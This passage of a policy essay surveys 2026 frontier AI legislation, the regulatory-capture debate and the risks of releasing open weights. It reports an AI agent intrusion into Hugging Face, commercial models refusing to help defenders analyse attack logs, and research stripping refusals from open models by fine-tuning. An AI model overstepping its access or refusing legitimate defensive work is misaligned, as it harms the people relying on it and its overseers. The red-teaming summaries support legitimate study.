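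The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful oversight, or escaping control. A legislator can support this definition without believing that AI might kill everyone. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and its duties increase with the size of the company. All developers of these models would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual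 audit of their compliance with it. The heaviest duties would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation to check continually that their risks are acceptable. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these testers, but not the models. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a tester's licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless the tester had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Because developers choose and pay their testers, the threat of revocation is an important check on a tester that wants to please its client.

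The bill defines "acceptable" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This revives the old disagreement about how likely a disaster is. Two competent testers could examine the same results and reach opposite verdicts because one thinks a disaster is a hundred times more likely than the other does. The bill leaves the method of measuring benefits and risks to regulations and each tester's approved plan.

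If a tester finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the limits on that power. A provisional order lasts 45 days, and the company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The company can ask for a rapid hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington and on to the appeals court. Breaking an order could cost the company $10 million a day.

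No federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe in any other way. The Commerce Department could not have relied on those grounds for its June letter, though it might still have cited a different danger to national security under export law.

The Senate has taken a different approach. Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would cover the most capable models and give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had published no text and were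 still discussing how much power the government should have.

They also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published principles in October that also gave the federal government a testing role. The case for government testers is partly practical. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no independent private market for such testing exists yet, so the government would have to do it at first and could hand it over gradually.

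The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent. It also identifies a weakness in a related proposal to require the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre could not block a model, and a developer could release the model if the evaluation missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would therefore not stop any releases, whereas the same staff shortage under a licensing system would keep every new model off the market.

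A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency power to order companies to slow or shut down a model it considered too dangerous. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, prepared the bill days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that it covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that required more than $100 million of computing to train. These companies would have to keep the technical means to shut the model down, and defying an order could cost them $20 million a day. Developers who publish their weights would struggle to comply, since they cannot switch off other people's copies.

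The attack also affected the FRONTIER Act. In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models and pressed for a committee vote in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026) shows that the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its two-year term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

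### Which of Howard's objections still apply

Licensing and a power to block differ mainly in what happens when officials do nothing. Under licensing, a model can't be released until officials approve it, while the FRONTIER Act lets the release go ahead unless the Secretary justifies stopping it. Howard's complaint that newcomers would need a board's permission to compete therefore applies to licensing but largely not to the bill, whose most expensive duties fall on companies that already spend billions. His fear that bad rules would be impossible to undo is also somewhat weaker against the bill, because each order expires within 90 days.

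Howard's worry about concentrated power applies to both. A Secretary of Commerce who can halt a company's research holds much of the power he feared in a licensing board, and might use it against a company that had offended the president. Hearings and courts make that harder, but 45 days off the market could badly hurt a company even if it eventually won.

Enforcement depends on what the government wants to stop. A public release is easy to see, so the government can block one without monitoring anyone's computer. Stopping a dangerous training run or internal use requires someone inside the company to notice and report it. The government cannot enforce a licence requirement or an emergency order against a developer it does not know about.

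Howard's argument about open models is the hardest to answer under either system. Testers can judge a closed model together with its filters and the company's monitoring of users, but for an open-weight model they have to allow for anything that strangers might do to it after release, including removing its refusals. The FRONTIER Act calls for a balance of benefits and risks rather than the guarantee of safety that Howard expected, so an open model could still pass. But passing would usually be harder for an open model than for an equally capable closed one.

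## The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2023, LeCun accused the heads of the leading AI companies of attempting regulatory capture, an old concept from economics. Critics have used the charge ever since against licences, mandatory tests and disclosure laws. The charge is attractive partly because people can use it to reject a safety law without arguing about extinction.

### Stigler's theory and Yandle's Baptists

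The classic source on regulatory capture is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, a University of Chicago economist, started from the fact that the state can force people to do things, which gives every industry a reason to seek the state's help. As a rule, he argued, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry could ask for money, but new firms would enter the market to share it, so it does better to ask for control over who may enter. For example, American quotas on imported oil cost the public $5 billion a year, although the oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

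Stigler tested the theory on the truck weight limits that every American state had in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, the limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railway journeys were longer (and trucks less of a threat), and where the roads were better. One would expect these correlations if interest groups shaped the rules, though they can't show what the legislators were thinking.

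Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his paper. A critic in ProMarket complains that Stigler's words "as a rule" claim too much. The economist Sam Peltzman holds a milder view, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Rules that do protect people can still favour large firms. Small innovators struggle to afford to prove that a drug is safe, and many small American banks disappeared because of the cost of complying with the safety rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

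In 1983, Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* how such rules win support. Baptists campaign for laws closing bars on Sundays because they disapprove of drink, while bootleggers support the same laws because they sell drink illegally when the bars are shut. The arrangement works best when the law addresses a widely shared public concern. The Baptists may be sincere, and right about alcohol. In the AI version, the researchers who fear extinction are the Baptists and the leading developers are the bootleggers.

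### How it could work in AI

The simplest way regulation can favor large companies is through a compliance cost that does not grow with company size. Suppose a law costs every developer $10 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 10% for one with $100 million. If both previously had an 8% profit margin, the large company's profit falls from $1.6 billion to $1.59 billion, while the small one goes from an $8 million profit to a $2 million loss and may have to close.

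The large company does not automatically gain from this. If it took over all of its rival's customers at the same profit margin, it would earn an extra $8 million and still be $2 million worse off than before the law. Supporting the law pays only if the law removes several such rivals, or one that would have grown much larger. If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the small company pays nothing and gains a slight advantage. But a company that reaches $500 million loses a quarter of its $40 million profit, which gives it a reason to stay below the threshold.

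Established firms can also help to write the standards. Yandle's example is the London weavers, who got a clause into Magna Carta requiring all cloth to match the London size. AI regulation seems especially open to this. Besides officials' reliance on the companies' expertise, which Anderljung and colleagues had warned of, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to the speed of technical change and the concentration of resources in a few firms. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up.

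In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he had briefed the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other leading laboratories before going public. Such a body might attract experts whom a government department could not, but it might also let leading companies influence the tests that future competitors have to pass.

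### The accusers and the replies

Andrew Ng made the charge in an interview with the Australian Financial Review in October 2023. According to Business Insider, he said that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He called that fear a "weapon for lobbyists" who wanted laws that would badly damage open-source developers. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he was particularly worried about burdensome licensing. Altman, whom Ng had taught at Stanford, responded a few days later at Cambridge. He said he respected Ng but added, "I respectfully disagree", according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI's Sam Altman debacle reflects a wider debate over AI safety*. Hassabis, who denied LeCun's version of the charge, told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Chicago, that he raised the subject early because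 he did not want to begin work on rules "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the argument to senators on 6 December 2023 at one of Schumer's closed forums. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he attributed the talk of extinction to a "loud chorus" with "minimal or no data". He predicted that licensing would lead to rules that "incumbent behemoths will exploit" at the expense of start-ups. His firm makes its money by investing in start-ups. He also told the senators, incorrectly, that the AI industry had recently solved the problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions.

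On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

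A week later, Amodei (2025) replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that SB 53, the California disclosure law that Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He slightly overstated the exemption, since some of the law's reporting duties apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute his account of how such laws affect smaller companies. Amodei added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. But those customers mostly build products on its models. A rule that kept out a rival model developer would do them little direct harm, though it could leave them with fewer suppliers.

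The quarrel resumed in August 2026 on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated the capture charge and warned against "a DMV for AI", referring to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite extensive rules on food and labour. The comparison shows that regulation need not end competition, but a restaurant is far cheaper to start than a frontier AI company.

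In his own reply, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the frontier companies, including itself, and help smaller competitors. For example, the tests it had urged the government to adopt would be stricter for the most capable models than for less capable ones. He argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation because it needs so much computing, and that fair institutions can spread power by making decisions according to rules instead of personal influence.

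AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, made a nearly opposite accusation in April 2026. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives direct attention to future catastrophes to make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and to make themselves seem the only people able to control what they have made. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 but did not observe it, and that von der Leyen spoke of extinction that September just before praising voluntary rules.

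Sacks believes the industry's warnings lead to too much regulation, while Kayser-Bril believes they lead to too little. A company could want both, with strict rules for hypothetical future models and none for the products it sells today. But Kayser-Bril has no direct evidence of such a plan. He thinks executives probably noticed how well the warnings worked, rather than meeting in secret to agree on them. Outsiders would find that hard to distinguish from executives saying what they believe.

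### What the companies supported

If the leading developers were using fear to keep out competitors, they would support expensive rules in private as well as in public. They would resist exemptions for small companies, press for limits on open-weight models, and spend their political money on candidates who favoured regulation.

Altman's request for licences in May 2023 fits the charge of regulatory capture well, but OpenAI's later record does not. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. According to The Decoder, Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly support the milder SB 53 the next year. The Decoder also mentions reports that OpenAI had used legal threats to pressure the bill's supporters. A company that wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors could have supported either bill. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that favour regulation in public are much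 less supportive in private, whereas a company seeking protection from competitors would be at least as supportive in private.

OpenAI and Google signed an open letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, even though both sell access to closed ones. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Amodei insisted, however, that the company had never called for a ban.

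That leaves Anthropic as the company whose record best fits the charge. It has backed state laws and proposed a regulator, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that would screen advanced models before release. Some details count against the charge, including SB 53's revenue exemption and Amodei's statement that Anthropic, which was "ambivalent" about SB 1047, objected to that bill's lower threshold. SB 53's requirement that large developers publish their safety protocols does not count against it. Anthropic had published its own voluntarily since 2023, so the law placed little new burden on it, as the former staffer would have expected, though it also gained little on OpenAI and Google, which had published theirs too. Lenient testing for companies behind the frontier does not count against the charge either, because it helps them only until they catch up and face the full procedure.

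The export controls of June 2026 also show that capture would be a risky business plan. Anthropic had spent years asking the government to take dangerous models seriously, and then lost the use of two of its own models for nearly three weeks. Stigler had foreseen the general problem when he described the limits on what an industry can get from regulation. Among other limits, he noted that procedures are slow and costly, that small firms win more influence than they have in the market, and that politics lets powerful outsiders into the industry's affairs.

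The record is hard to reconcile with a joint plan by the leading companies to have themselves regulated. It is not enough to determine Anthropic's motives, because a company that sincerely feared catastrophe might support many of the same bills as one that wanted protection from newcomers.

### Capture by weak rules

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By this definition, capture doesn't require strict rules, and it can occur when companies weaken or prevent a law. A company can also lobby hard for a law that serves the public interest without causing capture.

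In January and February 2024, Wei's team interviewed 17 experts on AI policy from government, universities and civil society, and none from companies that develop general-purpose models. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies were not seeking legal barriers to competition because they had not yet turned their products into a successful business. That reason no longer holds, since Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. The other said that legal barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. That is still a fair point about frontier models, but less so about cheap open-weight models.

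Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured. They were more concerned about how companies shape the discussion. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, and the arguments they had heard were mostly against regulation: that America must win an arms race with China, that safety comes at the expense of innovation, or that open source drives economic growth. By one count the study cites, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. The sample of 17 is small, and it excludes company employees, who know best what companies want but also have the most reason to hide it.

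A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It examined 100 news articles, most of them Reuters reports from around the AI summits of 2023 to 2025, and found 249 instances of 27 methods of influence, from lobbying to breaking existing laws. The most common justification that appeared alongside these was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%. None of the 11 recurring justifications was that AI might cause a catastrophe.

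This is awkward for Ng and Sacks, and also for Kayser-Bril, but it is not conclusive. The researchers took 25 of the articles from their own collection because that collection dealt with capture. Judging what counts also took some interpretation, and the two people reading each article had chosen exactly the same methods in only 21 cases before discussion. News reports also miss what executives say in private meetings.

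Even some opponents of regulation doubt that AI companies seek it to block competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, finds that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for such barriers in recent decades. It also warns that lawyers, hospitals, universities and media companies, whose business AI threatens, might persuade a regulator to hold AI back. They too would be bootleggers, even if they didn't build AI themselves.

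### The money in the 2026 elections

Campaign spending shows more clearly what companies and investors want, because it costs them money. Most of it went through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with the candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants faster development and lighter regulation. By late June it had raised over $100 million and entered nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Its main opponent was Public First, a network that favours safety rules and has received money from Anthropic.

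Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives the main figures. An OpenAI executive and investors in the company supplied much of Leading the Future's money. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June, but said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future then became cautious, and by 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still held $34 million. Sledge also found that it had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

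The networks' win rates are a poor measure of their influence, because they often backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* describes two early primaries in which Leading the Future's conservative affiliate spent $747,550 and $511,025 on candidates who each won more than half the vote and avoided a run-off. In November, AI and cryptocurrency groups, which had spent $250 million between them, backed the winner in every safe race they entered, but most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The AI groups' biggest bet of the general election failed in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's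 anti-regulatory efforts".

Public First was hardly neutral. Democrats won both houses of Congress that day, so many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their advertising. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the Democratic victories partly to anger over data centres, but a voter who dislikes a data centre next door may have no opinion on safety testing. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, in one firm's polling, AI had risen in importance to voters faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

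The direction of the spending matters more to the capture charge than its results. The industry's largest network spent against regulation, including millions against the sponsor of a bill like those that capture was supposed to produce. Anthropic spent in support of regulation, which is equally consistent with Sacks's account of the company and with its own.

### Whether a speaker gains and whether the claim is true

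If Sacks is right that Anthropic warns of catastrophe because warnings bring favourable laws, its warnings are poor evidence of danger, since it would have issued them even if they were false. The right response would be to ignore them and judge the risk by the remaining evidence. It would be a mistake to conclude that AI is safe, because the warnings would not be evidence of safety either.

The same skepticism applies to the accusers. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of capture accusations that serve the accuser's own business, and cite LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. If listeners set aside everyone with money at stake, they still have people such as Hinton and Bengio on one side and Melanie Mitchell on the other, along with the surveys of researchers and any tests of the models that outsiders can repeat. Financial interest does not explain the disagreement among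 these sources.

Motives are more useful for judging the text of a bill than for judging the size of the danger. A real danger can lead to a rule that mainly protects large companies, and Peltzman thought drug-testing rules partly had this effect. A company can also exaggerate a danger and end up with a rule that hurts its own business. Before voting, a senator can find out which companies a bill exempts, who will write its tests, who pays the testers, and what happens to a small developer once it crosses the threshold.

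## What releasing a model's weights changes about risk

In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's closed models, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which reached more than three million downloads a month. If testers find a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI can publish a better model and ask everybody to switch, but it cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to explain why open-weight models need safety methods of their own.

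### What the developer gives up

Websites that host a model can remove it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this is a real obstacle for people who would misuse it casually. A determined person can still get the model from someone who kept a copy.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. Hosting services are a partial exception, because a host knows which model its customers are running. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with these hosts. Open-weight models are also harder to fix. A company can fix a closed model for every user at once, but a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who install it, and attackers have no reason to install it.

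Releasing a model's weights makes its safeguards easier to remove. Anyone who runs the model independently can leave out the filters that block dangerous requests and answers in closed models. Users can also strip out the model's refusals on purpose or damage them by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can erode refusals. Several of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

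Closed models share some of these weaknesses. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers cheaply removed a closed model's safeguards through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, though OpenAI could at least change or close that service. Attackers might also steal closed weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft by December 2025, but they report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers.

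### What other people gain

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's staff had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused to analyse the records because they contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, so they did not have to send the evidence to another company. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes this as a case of safeguards obstructing a defender, but adds that one incident cannot show how often this happens. The main intruder was an unreleased research model at OpenAI, so a rule about publishing weights would not have prevented the attack.

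Hospitals and banks can use an open-weight model without sending patient or customer records to its developer, but they need the hardware to run it. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for that model, which is beyond a small hospital's means. Much smaller open models run on ordinary computers.

Outside researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally. They also need a copy that stays available, because companies regularly retire closed models, and nobody can then repeat the experiments. To learn where a model's biases came from, researchers also need the training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep private.

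Open-weight models also put pressure on prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) quotes one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted programming costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with one from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Gomes adds that only 30 countries have public data centres with the chips that AI requires, which means many other countries can adapt a model but not train a large one. Publishing weights does little to change the market for those chips, which very few companies still control.

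### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues offer a method for estimating marginal risk, on which many sceptics rest their reply to the misuse argument:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The assessor first describes the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. In the second and third steps, she estimates how much of this harm already happens and what defences exist against it. In the fourth, she looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse. She then asks how easily defenders could adapt, and ends by stating her assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had added to the risk, but did not call them wrong.

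They assessed the marginal risk in two cases themselves. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images. People had long made these with Photoshop, but open image models let non-experts make them of a particular person, on a laptop or even a phone, and there were already real victims. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because hackers already had such tools, defenders used them too, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models.

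The second verdict now looks dated. It assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes a test of GLM 5.3 that the research group reported in October 2026. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

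Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative.

### How small additions build up

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up even if each looks acceptable. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses AI to kill thousands of people, and a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 0.3 percentage points. Ten developers in turn release a slightly better model than the last, and each release adds 0.2 points. The regulator follows its rule and approves all ten, and the annual risk triples to 3%.

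This happens because the tenth developer compares its model with a world that already contains the other nine. The regulator could instead measure every release against the original 1%, but then the second model would fail even though it added no more risk than the first. A limit on total risk would avoid that unfairness until the limit was reached, but someone would still have to decide how much total risk is tolerable.

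A related problem arises when two companies are about to publish equally capable models. Each can truthfully say that its release adds no risk because the other will publish anyway, yet the two releases together may add a lot. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes more generally that assessors often struggle to agree on what the world would look like without a release.

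### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had expert staff and millions of dollars of computing time. Acting as that attacker, they trained the model until it almost never refused, without making it less capable, and trained it further to do as well as possible in biology and hacking.

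They mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

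The extra training in hacking barely helped. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from using time and tools poorly or stopping too early. Models have since become much better at long tasks.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology, and OpenAI went ahead with it. Their method is stricter than the usual test, which counts how often the published version refuses. But the rival open models used for comparison did not get the same hostile training, so they probably looked weaker than they were. The tests were also harmless substitutes for real attacks. The team cautioned that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels through small steps, and advised developers to consider total as well as marginal risk.

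### How many months open models trail

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend on the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with its estimate of three months the previous October. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a gap of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten where they are private. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, or the questions may have leaked into the training data.

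The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. It used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks, one of which involves a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open models it tested in 2026 matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which are both open.

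In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 to be the strongest open model so far, but well behind the leading American ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on software flaws, finds a longer delay, with open models taking up to 10 to 14 months to match the independence of the first closed system that could find and confirm flaws.

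AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the gap held steady at four to seven months, open models would match them between August and November, though AISI warned that its results could not predict this. The wait also varies by attacker, since a spy agency might steal a closed model sooner and a small gang might not have the hardware to run an open one.

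### Safeguards for open weights

The most promising safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing texts on subjects such as bioweapons from its training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering was ten times more effective at preventing hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

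Filtering training data does not always work. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Filtering may be even less suitable for limiting a model's hacking ability, because repairing software takes much the same knowledge as attacking it.

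Researchers are also looking for training methods that make refusals harder to remove. Casper and colleagues say that anyone with enough data and effort can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to increase the data and effort required. That may still stop people with little skill or patience. But the leading open models of 2026 had weak safeguards, which hardly interfered with AISI's tests, and Kimi K3 helped the government testers with attacks without refusing.

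### Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders

Commey asks whom a developer delays by keeping its weights private. Organised attackers might steal the model, distil it or wait for a competitor's release, while a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software can probably only wait. As an illustration, he supposes that attackers need 1.05 years on average to get a substitute and defenders need 1.43. If the chance of getting one stays constant over time, the probability that a group has one after *t* years is

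1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is one divided by the average wait, or about 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, the probability is 61% for attackers and 50% for defenders. Publishing the weights at the start would have given both groups the model for certain, so it adds 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders.

On those figures, publication helps defenders more, but it helps casual attackers most, because they might never have found a substitute. The outcome depends on how many casual attackers there are, how much damage they do and how well defenders use what they get. Commey compares four policies, from strict control to release with minimal restrictions, and each is best under some assumptions. He lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including both waiting times.

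Gomes argues that restrictions push people towards unsupervised models and providers outside Western regulation. His evidence is mainly about smuggled chips and office workers who use forbidden chatbots. It makes the effect plausible, but we can learn little from it about serious attackers.

In computer security, the case for wide access is that defenders can examine their own systems more easily than outsiders can, and that thousands of people look after software that no AI company will ever check. Zhang doubts that this is enough, because defenders have to deal with every flaw while an attacker needs only one, and many defenders do not yet trust AI to change important systems. He cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. The Firefox test points to a further problem, which is that publishing a fix can help attackers until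 users install it. Wide access should therefore help defenders most where updates are fast, and least in places such as hospitals with old equipment that nobody updates.

Biological defences are slower to deploy than software fixes, which people can download. A vaccine takes time to design, test, manufacture and distribute. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Much of the defence, such as screening DNA orders and stockpiling medicines, also falls to a limited number of companies and agencies, which could be given supervised access to closed models. The argument that releasing weights helps many defenders is therefore weaker for biology.

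Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in planning a biological attack. Models have improved a great deal since, and AISI reports that they now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. If developers can filter training data reliably, they might be able to publish a model that is strong at programming but knows little about pathogens.

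### Where beliefs about extinction matter

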